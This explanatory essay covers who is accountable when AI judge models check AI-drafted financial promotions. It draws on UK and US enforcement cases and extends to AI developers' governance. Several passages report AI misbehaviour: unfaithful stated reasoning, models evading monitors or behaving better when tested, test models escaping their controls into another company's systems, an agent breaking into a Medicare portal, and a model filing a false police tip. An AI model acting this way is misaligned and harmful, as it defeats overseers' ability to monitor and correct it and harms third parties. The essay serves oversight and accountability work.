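Storage space is not a good reason to keep incomplete records. If each record takes up 50 kilobytes, mostly for the text of the rules, three years of records at 10,000 promotions a month come to 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Personal data is a better reason to limit what goes in the record, because UK data protection law bars firms from keeping it longer than they need it. The firm can store the list of recipients separately, with its own deletion date, and put only a reference to it in the record.

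Nobody should be able to alter the file afterwards to make it look better. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system that tracks every change and can restore the original. The UK firm would be wise to do the same, and to prevent the model's owner and both models from editing the log.

### Why the judge's written reasons are weak evidence

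An investigator will probably read the judge's reason first, because it is the only entry in the file that looks like an explanation. The reason given for the bond promotion is true, since the text did explain the fund's aim and state its fee. But it could not have covered the rule on risk warnings, because the judge was never given that rule. Even an accurate account of how the judge reached its verdict would leave out the selection of rules, the threshold and the supplier's update.

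There is also little reason to assume that the account is accurate, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. If the judge gives its verdict first, the reasons come too late to have affected it. In designs like the Capital One prototype, where the model writes its reasoning before the verdict, the reasoning can influence the verdict, but so can features of the input that don't appear in the reasoning.

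Turpin, Michael and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. A current judge may do better than those older models, so the validator should run a similar experiment on the firm's own judge.

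One version starts with 200 drafts that the judge passed while citing a clear risk warning. The validator deletes the warnings and runs the judge again. If it still passes 60 of them, the warning did not decide those 60 cases, even though the judge cited it. Another version takes 200 drafts that the judge flagged and adds something that should make no difference, such as a line stating that the legal department has approved the text. If 30 now pass and none of the reasons mention the line, the firm has found an influence that it could not have found by reading the reasons.

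Human reviewers also rationalise, and a compliance officer's note may be no more faithful than the judge's. But the officer can answer questions about what happened and has something to lose by lying. If the firm prompts the judge in September to explain why it passed a promotion in July, the model has no memory of doing so. It generates a new explanation from whatever the firm supplies, and the model version may have changed since July. The firm should label any such text as a later analysis and never add it to the original record as the reason for the verdict.

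The judge's original reasons are still worth keeping as claims about the draft, which a person can check against the text. They also show what information compliance staff had. If the reasons for 8,000 of the month's 9,170 passes are worded almost identically, somebody should have asked whether the judge was responding to each draft at all.

### The file for the system

A verdict file shows what happened to one promotion but almost nothing about the care that went into the system. The firm needs a second file to show that care. The head of compliance will be most concerned with what each document proves about what she knew.

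| Document | Contents at the invented firm | Evidence of what the head of compliance knew |
|---|---|---|
| Approval paper | The version approved, the board's limit on false passes, and any objections | What she accepted on the day she signed |
| Validation report | The 50 false passes to expect each month, and the catch rate for each kind of rule | The judge's known weaknesses, if she received the report |
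| Sampling results | Violations found among the 600 passes that people read each month | Whether she had warning that the judge was getting worse, if the results reached her |
| Escalation log | Each trigger, who responded and how fast | Only the faults that someone passed up to her |
| Committee minutes | The figures discussed, the questions asked and the decisions made | What she heard and how she reacted |
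| Supplier assurances | Promises of notice, test claims and answers to the firm's questions | What the supplier told her, which may not have been true |
| Handover notes | Known faults and unfinished repairs | What she knew when she took over the job |

The approval paper, the minutes and the handover notes are the most direct evidence if she signed the paper, attended the meeting and acknowledged the notes. The other documents prove what somebody at the firm knew. To connect them to her, the file needs the date she received each one, and preferably her reply.

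Dashboards make poor evidence because their figures change. Suppose the head of compliance looked at the sampling results on 4 July, five days before the bond promotion, on a screen that updates every night. By the time the FCA asks, the screen shows December's figures and nobody can establish what she saw. Saving a copy of each monthly report, with a list of recipients, solves this with almost no effort.

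The file should also preserve her reasoning. Suppose June's sample contained six violations, when the validator's test implied about three. Chance alone would produce six or more in roughly one month in nine, so waiting for another month's figures might have been reasonable. If the minutes record that she asked about this, heard the answer and ordered a larger sample for July, they support her even though the bond promotion went out. If they record only that the committee "noted the report", they prove that she had the warning but omit what she did about it.

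Supplier assurances deserve the most scepticism. A letter promising two weeks' notice of any change helps explain why the head of compliance didn't expect an update on 7 July, but it doesn't show that the updated judge worked. The letter is also a much weaker defence if the nightly test raised an alarm that day and nobody read it.

Missing records can count against a manager. Some managers might still prefer to keep fewer, believing that regulators can't prove knowledge that nobody wrote down. That is also unfair to the next manager, who takes over the AI judge without its history.

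The firm should start the system file on the day it approves the judge and add to it as it goes. If staff assemble the file after a complaint, they will be tempted to include only the documents that help the firm, and the FCA will have reason to wonder what they left out.

The minimum retention period may also be too short to protect the people named in the file. The FCA has six years from learning of a senior manager's misconduct to begin action. A firm that keeps its promotion records for only three years could lawfully delete the bond file before the head of compliance has to defend her decisions. She may have left the firm by then, so she should ask for a written right of access to both files when she leaves.

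## When a verdict proves wrong: deciding who is at fault

Regulators do not seem to have published a decision about a judge model that passed something it should have stopped. The closest cases involve managers who relied on other controls. Two are particularly useful, one about a British executive who trusted a supplier's letter and the other about an American compliance chief who certified a monitoring programme that didn't work.

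### The letter that TSB's technology chief relied on

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers from a computer platform run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. The data arrived intact, but the website, app, phone lines and branches had serious problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, held SMF18, the same function as the invented firm's head of marketing. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out what he knew and what he told the board.

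SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, built the new platform and was going to run it with the help of 85 subcontractors. On 5 April, about two weeks before the move and with some tests unfinished, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready. It also mentioned confirmations from three of the four subcontractors it considered critical, which it had requested only the day before. The fourth arrived on 10 April. Most of these assurances came with a list of tasks or tests still to complete.

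On 17 April Abarca attested to the board that SABIS was prepared, and wrote of its confirmation, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's 972 pages of papers included his single paragraph on the supplier but not the confirmation letter itself.

The PRA criticised him mostly for questions he hadn't asked. He didn't request an updated letter once the remaining tests were done, or further formal assurance from the subcontractors. He didn't check whether SABIS had looked critically at what the subcontractors told it. He also didn't make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after services that had already moved to the new platform, including mobile banking and cash machines, ran into trouble. The contracts met the PRA's outsourcing rules, but that was no defence, because the PRA expects a firm's actual oversight to match what its contracts set out.

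The PRA based the fine on Abarca's gross income for the previous tax year, £777,356.86. It took 15% of that for the seriousness of the breach, which gave £116,600. He had made no profit from the breach, so the PRA had none to take away. It didn't reduce the figure for his cooperation and clean record or increase it for deterrence. A 30% discount for settling early brought the fine to £81,620, or between five and six weeks' pay. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. TSB had already been fined £48.65 million and had paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

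The PRA brought the case under the conduct rule on reasonable steps, so it concerned Abarca's own behaviour. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that this leaves open whether a senior manager might be liable for subordinates' failings. Because the case settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

Still, Abarca's case closely resembles one that could arise with a judge model. Suppose the supplier tells the invented firm's head of compliance that it expects the next version to perform at least as well as the current one. If she approves the new version because of that statement, she has accepted a prediction when she needed a test result. Her best argument would be that her decision was smaller in scale, because the PRA tied what it expected of Abarca to the risks of a large and complex project on which the whole bank depended.

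### An improper certificate at Robinhood Crypto

In August 2022 New York's financial regulator, NYDFS, fined Robinhood Crypto, the US broker Robinhood's cryptocurrency arm, $30 million for failures in its cybersecurity and its controls on money laundering. According to Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto*, the company was still monitoring transactions by hand when it averaged 106,000 of them a day, worth $5.3 million. It generated reports on unusual activity only when transactions totalled more than $250,000 over six months. At an average of $50 a transaction, a customer would have needed about 5,000 transactions to reach that threshold. The company filed two suspicious activity reports in the period examiners reviewed.

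White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services Imposes $30 Million Fine* reports that a consultant warned the company in 2019 that its manual process had "minimal value" and urged it to bring in its planned software sooner. By October 2020, 4,378 alerts were waiting to be read, and the software did not arrive until 2021.

The compliance chief nevertheless certified that the programme had complied in 2019 with Part 504, New York's rule on transaction monitoring. NYDFS called the certificate improper, and noted that the head of anti-money-laundering at a sister company had acknowledged the programme did not comply. Paul, Weiss believe this was the first public case in which the regulator cited a violation of Part 504.

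Robinhood Crypto's compliance chief had no direct support staff, reported to the person who ran product operations, and had too little experience for the job in NYDFS's view. NYDFS imposed the penalty on the company. Insurance Journal's *Robinhood Crypto to Pay New York $30M for Cybersecurity, Anti-Laundering Violations* (2022) reports that the company could not use insurance to pay it. FindKnowDo's *Crypto Trading Platform Settles NYDFS Charges for BSA/AML and Cybersecurity Deficiencies* reports that the company could not seek reimbursement or claim a tax deduction.

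Neither case involved AI, and part of Robinhood Crypto's problem was that it had automated too little. No regulator appears to have penalised an individual over a failed automated control in a well-known case from 2025 or 2026, though a less prominent case may exist. Lawyers expect such cases. In a 2025 briefing, Regulation Tomorrow named chief technology officers, chief risk officers and other managers who oversee technology, risk or compliance as people the FCA might hold accountable for weak controls over AI. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA will act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. Until it does, we can only infer who would be at fault for a judge model's mistake from older cases and the wording of the rules.

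### Four versions of the bond promotion

The invented firm's promotion offered "steady income" from a bond fund, left out the risk of loss, and reached 40,000 customers after the judge model approved it. The firm is liable however the error happened. According to CMS's *FCA Mills Review*, the system's complexity is not a valid defence. Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* that the data protection regulator takes a similar position on personal data.

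The head of compliance signed the approval that let promotions go out without a person reading them first, so she has to explain the control in every version below. Whether she or anyone else is at fault depends on the facts.

If no registered principal approved the promotion, the American brokerage has broken Rule 2210, and the supervisor who allowed it may also be held responsible, however good the AI judge was. The American column therefore assumes that FINRA's July proposal has taken effect and that the brokerage's procedures properly allow simple messages to go out without a person reading them first.

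| What happened | Fault under the UK test | Fault under the US test | What the supplier may owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The validator had tested the whole chain, and this was one of the 50 false passes expected that month | Probably nobody's | Probably nobody's; the supervisor has the statutory defence | Nothing, unless it guaranteed an error rate |
| Nobody had tested the judge | The head of compliance; also the chief risk officer, if validation was his job | The supervisor, or the president if there was no supervisor | Damages, if it misstated the judge's performance |
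| A test had raised an alarm, and nobody acted | Whoever received the alarm; the head of compliance too, if she hadn't made sure that alarms reached someone who would act | A supervisor who ignored a red flag | Little, for losses after the alarm |
| The supplier had changed the model without notice | Depends on whether the firm checked for changes | The same | Damages, if it had promised notice and the change caused the false pass |

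The first version is the most uncomfortable, because the head of compliance knew that about 50 bad promotions would go out and approved the system anyway. The FCA could argue that she could have avoided a breach she had forecast. Her answer is that human reviewers would have let through 100, if they catch 80% of violations. Reading the least certain drafts would not have helped either, since the judge gave this one a score of 0.96. It is hard to name a step she should have taken, short of having a person read everything.

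The American statutory defence gives much the same result, since a tested chain with monthly sampling should qualify as a reasonable system.

In the second version, the head of compliance would have a poor defence if she argued that a test would have made no difference because the judge might have performed well and she would have approved it anyway. The PRA found that Abarca's failings contributed to TSB's disruption without claiming that a better letter would have prevented it. In the United States, FINRA can charge the supervisor over the untested system alone.

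In the third version, fault depends on who received the alarm. Suppose the nightly test failed on 7 July and sent a message to the model's owner, who assumed it was a glitch. The owner may have broken the ordinary conduct rule on due skill, care and diligence. The head of compliance doesn't automatically share that fault, but she is in trouble if she knew that the owner routinely dismissed alarms, or if she had never asked how many there were. If the message went to her and she didn't read it, the case against her is simpler than the one against Abarca, who had at least received reassurance.

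When the supplier changes the model without notice, blame depends more on the firm's own monitoring than on the lack of notice. A head of compliance who relied on a promise of notice and ran no nightly tests is again in Abarca's position. If the nightly tests ran and passed because the new fault affected only wording missing from the test set, she has probably done enough.

### Recovering the money from the supplier

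Suppose 800 of the 40,000 customers each invested £5,000 in the fund, which then fell by 6%. Together they lost £240,000. Once the firm has compensated them, it can try to recover the money from the supplier, but it faces three obstacles.

One is the contract, because software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid over the previous year. If the judge costs 20p a draft, the firm pays £24,000 a year, so a cap at that level would cover a tenth of the loss. An English court can strike down an unreasonable cap in standard terms, but it is less likely to do so for a financial firm that took legal advice and signed. Because the cap depends on fees, a cheaper judge comes with a lower cap, and a firm that replaces ten reviewers with a £24,000 service also gives up most of its chance of compensation.

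The firm also has to prove that the supplier's breach caused the loss. Suppose the supplier changed the model without giving the two weeks' notice it had promised. The firm's selection software had left the rule on risk warnings off the checklist, so the old version might also have passed the draft promotion. To test this, the firm could run it through each version 100 times with the same checklist. If the old version flags it 90 times and the new one 5 times, the firm's claim is strong. If both versions flag it only 5 times, the breach probably caused no loss.

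The third obstacle is that fines can be hard to pass on. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that a supermarket could not recover a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed for the breach. A firm's claim against a supplier for an FCA fine would differ in some ways but could fail on similar public policy grounds. A manager's own fine is even harder to pass on, because FCA rules prohibit the firm from paying it and prohibit insurance against it.

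The most valuable contract terms are therefore probably those that prevent a loss or help prove its cause. The firm should ask for notice of changes, the right to stay on the old version for a few months, and access to retired versions during a dispute. A higher liability cap is also worth asking for, but a supplier that charges 20p a draft has little reason to cover losses from its customers' marketing.

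### What the rules assume a manager can do

Personal accountability makes sense if the manager can know about the risk, control the process and question whoever did the work. Sheldon Mills doubted similar assumptions when he began his review for the FCA in January. According to Burning Cost (2026), a blog about pricing models, he observed that the existing framework relies on models changing rarely, behaving predictably and leaving identifiable people accountable.

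A manager with a tested judge knows the average risk but may not know about rare faults that neither model detects. Suppose both models get one unusual kind of bond wrong, and five bad promotions a month go out as a result. A random sample of 600 of the 9,170 passes has only about a 29% chance of including any of the five, so the firm would wait more than three months on average to see its first example. A manager could run every control described so far and still not know about the fault, and people aren't legally at fault for missing what a competent manager would also have missed.

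The head of compliance has less control over the judge model than it seems. They set the thresholds, approve the instructions and can stop publication, but the supplier decides how the model interprets English and when to replace it. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, correctly point out that the regime never required senior managers to perform every activity personally. Managers don't control what their employees think either, but employees know they can lose their jobs, which helps managers control their work. Fear of losing a job can't influence a judge model, so the manager has to rely on tests and limits instead.

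The FCA may be more cautious about its own use of AI than many firms are about theirs. Slaughter and May report that Mills recommended developing the regulator's supervisory AI up to the approver level, where human supervisors would still sign off on what the systems prepared, but not to the observer level. The invented firm has already gone further with its 9,000 automatic promotions.

The assumption that someone can be questioned about a decision fails most clearly, and questioning is also what a firm can do most to replace. Abarca could have telephoned SABIS and asked which tests were incomplete. The head of compliance can't usefully question the judge about July's verdict, but she can run it again on the same draft with one sentence changed, which no manager could do with an employee. If the supplier still offers the version of the judge that made the mistake, the result is often better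 evidence than an interview.

Fault is harder to assign when one model writes a promotion and another checks it. When people wrote promotions and a model checked them, an investigator could ask the writer why there was no risk warning. Now the only person involved in the drafting may be a marketing employee who asked for 80 words in a friendly tone and can't explain the omission.

### The responsibility gap, the crumple zone and many hands

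Philosophers and social scientists described these difficulties before language models were in use. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known account in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If so, Matthias argued, it would be unjust to hold either responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either. He concluded that society must give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

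A common reply is that someone made an informed choice, within their control, to use an unpredictable machine. This is convincing for three of the four versions of the bond promotion, because a manager who skips the test, ignores the alarm or never checks for updates has done something wrong, whether or not they could have predicted the individual verdict. It is not convincing for the first version, in which the manager chose carefully and the promotion misled people anyway.

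That leaves a gap in blame, but it may be harmless. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability from gaps in people's ability or duty to explain what happened and gaps in their sense of duty to prevent harm. The first version has only a gap in culpability. The head of compliance can explain her decision, has a duty to keep improving the system, and works for a firm that compensates the customers. People accept that no one is to blame when a careful surgeon's patient dies of a known complication. I would worry more about the scale. Fifty false passes a month is 600 a year, and if none of them is anyone's fault, nobody feels much pressure to halve that number.

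The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described nearly the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Much of the blame went to operators and pilots who had limited control over the automation.

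At the invented firm, the obvious person to blame is the compliance officer who reads flagged drafts and samples. If the bond promotion had been among the 600 in July's sample and the officer had missed it, the firm could easily have blamed the officer when answering to the FCA. The UK regime offers the officer some protection because it focuses on people senior enough to have changed the system. Abarca fits that description because he designed the migration programme, managed the supplier and earned over £700,000.

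Robinhood Crypto's compliance chief is much closer to Elish's idea. The chief signed the certificate but had hardly any of the staff or influence needed to make it true. By penalising the company, NYDFS avoided turning that person into a crumple zone. Some compliance professionals think the UK regime is less fair to them. Comsure's *End Personal Liability for Compliance Chiefs and MLROs* summarises an interview with Mark Taylor, who used to run financial crime compliance at Goldman Sachs for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Taylor calls for liability to move to chief executives and business leaders, arguing that the present rules make decisions "brittle" and don't change firms' culture.

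A fair test of whether someone should answer for an AI judge is whether they could have rejected it without being overruled. Taylor is right that a compliance chief without that power shouldn't be held responsible. But a head of compliance who can stop publication, set the thresholds and refuse to sign does have it, and exempting her would leave the approval of the judge to people who want the promotions published.

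The third and oldest problem is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the others did, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because that lets every individual off. He preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions contributed to the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused that person.

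The Senior Managers Regime combines the solution Thompson rejected with the one he preferred. It assigns responsibility by seniority in advance, and the regulator then examines what the responsible individual did. This worked at TSB, where the PRA could identify whose job it was to question the letter even though the supplier, 85 subcontractors, a board and several committees had all played a part. It works less well if everyone's contribution is small and excusable. A model in the chain makes that more likely, because each party can reasonably believe that another check will catch the mistake. Marketing takes less care because the judge will check the output, the validator because an officer reads a monthly sample, and the officer because the judge has already passed everything in that sample.

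### Four proposed remedies

Clearer guidance is the remedy with the most support. Parliament's Treasury Committee and Mills both asked for it, and Rundle wrote in November that AI exposes an accountability gap among senior managers. Guidance would help most in the versions where nobody tested the judge or checked for updates. If the FCA said that firms should test a judge on at least 250 known violations and repeat the test after every change, managers would know what to do and investigators would know what to look for. The risk is that firms would test on only 250 violations even if their promotions were unusually risky, and then point to the guidance. The FCA could reduce that risk by publishing worked examples for firms of different sizes, with the reasoning behind each number. No guidance would do much for customers affected by a well-tested judge's mistakes.

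A dedicated senior manager for AI would make it easier to identify who must answer for an untested model. UK regulators have rejected the idea, largely because it would move responsibility for AI away from the business that uses it. The TSB case supports their view to some extent. Abarca was the technology specialist, and the board relied on one paragraph from him instead of examining the supplier's letter. A head of marketing could easily rely on a chief AI officer's assurance in the same way. The role would be more useful if it were narrower, such as running validation and confirming in writing that every judge in use has passed.

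Stricter liability for the firm would address cases where nobody is at fault. The firm already breaks the rules whenever a promotion misleads, but in practice it pays mostly for breaches that customers or regulators notice. Suppose the average false pass costs customers £2,000, and a second judge would catch 20 more a month but require 61 hours of extra reading, which costs £2,440 at £40 an hour. If the firm had to find and compensate every customer who lost money, the second judge would save it £40,000 a month in compensation. If it pays only the one customer in fifty who complains, the saving is £800 and the second judge isn't worth the cost.

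Under stricter liability, a firm that pays for every false pass it finds has a reason to look less hard. A regulator could avoid this by basing charges on the rate of false passes in an independent sample, so that the firm gains nothing by not looking. Stricter liability should not replace personal accountability, or finance would return to the weak personal accountability it had before 2008.

Under a licensing system, a regulator or an approved tester would assess a judge model before any firm could use it. Nobody in the UK seems close to introducing this. Mills recommended the milder step of giving the FCA's AI Lab a permanent capability to assess models with their developers. A judge's error rate depends on each firm's rulebook and drafting model, so a licensed judge could still perform badly at the invented firm. Licences would also go out of date quickly because models are updated often.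 A manager might treat the licence as a reason to stop asking questions, as Abarca did with his supplier's contracts. And if firms all chose from the same few licensed judges, they would all miss the same violations. Regulation Tomorrow reports that Mills was already concerned about risks from shared models that supervisors can't see by looking at one firm at a time.

Licensing has an advantage over the other remedies because it would apply to the supplier. The FCA can fine the head of compliance for failing to notice an unannounced update, but it generally can't make the supplier announce one. Addleshaw Goddard report that the Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers brought under the Critical Third Parties Regime, which gives UK financial regulators direct oversight of suppliers that the Treasury designates. That could achieve much of the benefit of licensing without a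 licence for each model. The conditions worth imposing are notice of updates and access to old versions, which a firm would otherwise have to negotiate for itself. A supplier could provide both without promising that its judge works well, so the manager would still have to check that.

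## Applying finance's accountability rules to AI developers

The company that supplies the invented firm's judge model also uses models to check models. AI developers have models grade other models' answers during training, review code that AI agents write, and monitor agents for misbehaviour, all on a far larger scale than any investment firm. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review of its records in the summer of 2026 covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in ten million went badly wrong and a monitoring model caught 99% of those, it would still miss two serious incidents in two billion runs.

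Developers also face the risk that a more capable model could evade its monitor on purpose. The investment firm mostly doesn't have this problem, though its drafting model may stumble on wording that gets a bad promotion past the judge. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, has three risk tiers for loss of control. The second covers models that can reliably evade detection, even by a monitor that reads their written reasoning. Test results are weaker evidence about such a model, because it may behave better when it recognises a test. A manager at a developer could take every precaution expected of the invented firm's head of compliance and still know less about the error rate.

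### What makes personal accountability work

Managers in finance take their responsibilities seriously partly because of the six conditions below. AI developers are subject to few of them.

| Condition | In finance | For AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A licence to lose | Firms need authorisation to do business | No general licence; governments can hold back particular models |
| Prior approval of individuals | UK regulators vet senior managers before they start | None |
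| Written responsibilities | Each UK senior manager has a statement, which the regulator holds | The EU code asks companies to allocate responsibility for risk |
| A duty to notify | UK firms must report anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know | Developers must report certain serious incidents |
| Pay that can be withheld | Some regimes make firms defer bonuses for years | No rule specific to AI |
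| Bans | Regulators can bar people from the industry | No rule specific to AI |

The nearest American equivalent to a licence is informal. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Washington had twice intervened within five weeks to restrict or delay access to the most advanced ("frontier") models. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A blocked release can cost a developer far more than a fine. But executives can't design controls to meet unpublished criteria, and the whole company bears the cost, whoever made the mistake.

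Some of the six conditions depend on others. A regulator can't usefully ban someone from running a developer's safety tests unless it has defined that job and can stop the company from giving it to them. Deferred pay needs no such system, and it suits a business where misbehaviour can take a long time to surface. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the earliest of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 dated from the previous October. If OpenAI had paid the manager responsible a full bonus at the end of 2025, it would have had none of it left to withhold.

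### What the EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the written responsibilities of the UK regime. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, which means large-scale harm from the most capable models:

1. A board committee or other independent body oversees how the company manages the risk.
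2. Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, own it.
3. At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work.
4. Internal auditors or outside assessors give the board assurance that the system works.

This structure resembles a bank's three lines of defence with a board above them. The main difference is how much outsiders can learn from it. OpenAI's framework makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the code and has that company's board oversee systemic risk. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. The framework assigns neither duty to an individual. It lists several posts, including the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer, but only to say that their holders may propose changes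 to the framework. OpenAI could give each of them a written area of responsibility without creating any new jobs.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, describe their internal governance and follow what they publish. It also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Abarca, TSB's technology chief, paid a penalty of about a tenth of his annual income. A personal penalty can therefore matter more to the person making the decision, even when the sum is small.

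New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office inside NYDFS. The Act requires no certificate like the one banks file under Part 504, but NYDFS already has staff who know how to administer such a requirement.

### Who approves a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting this framework. In the breach, which happened that July, OpenAI models under test escaped their controls and got into the systems of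 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

By November, OpenAI had added a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before it goes to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. That document also introduces safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. The company calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

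A safety case for letting staff use a new model might make three claims: the model can't reach the internet, a monitoring model catches 95% of planted violations, and an operator can stop the model's output within 35 seconds. Each claim needs evidence, and the case must also explain why the three together are enough. If the monitor shares blind spots with the model it watches, it may catch fewer than 95% of real violations. Someone has to decide whether to accept that uncertainty.

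In a UK bank, the document recording that decision would name the person responsible for it. "OpenAI leadership" is too vague, because it still allows the old excuse that the decision was collective. The smallest useful change would be for one executive to sign each safety case and write down which weaknesses they accepted and why. If the Safety Advisory Group had recommended against release, its objection would go in the same file.

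### Outside assessors with desks in the building

Anthropic has tried to make its decisions easier for outsiders to check. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate.

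Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged this access in September and compared it to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. SE Gyges rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges pointed to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

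The last objection is the strongest. A bank examiner's powers come from statute, and a bank that dislikes the examiner's questions can't end the visit. Redactions are a practical problem too. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

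But Gyges goes too far in calling METR incapable of being a meaningful check. METR took no payment for the work and said publicly how much evidence Anthropic had removed. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports, expected Anthropic to change the public version accordingly, and promised another review if further changes affected its opinion. In bank guidance terms, METR has the expertise and some of the influence of a good validator but lacks the powers of a supervisor.

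Finance already has an arrangement that would help with redactions. The FCA can require a firm to obtain and pay for a report from an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The report goes to the FCA, which can read commercially sensitive evidence in confidence. If METR or another assessor reported to a public body in the same way, Anthropic could still keep secrets out of the published version, but the public body could see them and might act on them. ARI makes a related argument in its proposals for federal law, that private assurers can never substitute for public authority.

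### Two incidents and the time it took to report them

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

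OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

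The Philadelphia case took almost as long. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. Police were unaware of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, so the delay probably did little harm, but it could have been serious if detectives had followed up the tip.

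Financial firms have much less time to report a serious computer incident. The table compares some of their deadlines with those for AI developers.

| Rule | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US banks, computer-security rule | The bank's main federal regulator | 36 hours after the bank determines that a serious incident has occurred |
| EU financial firms, Digital Operational Resilience Act | The firm's regulator | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
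| Australian banks, information security standard | The prudential regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware of a material incident |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The new office in NYDFS | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
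| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A 72-hour rule that covered the Medicare breach would have brought the notice forward by nearly four weeks, from 10 September to 15 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because the clock starts only when a company knows about a breach. With written responsibilities, different people would probably have to explain the two delays. The executive in charge of monitoring would answer for the 54 days, and whoever was in charge of notification for the next 29.

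Neither incident would clearly have triggered SB 53's deadline. The law covers "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a government website without hurting anyone probably falls outside that definition. The FCA's duty is broader and would surely cover a firm whose software broke into a government system.

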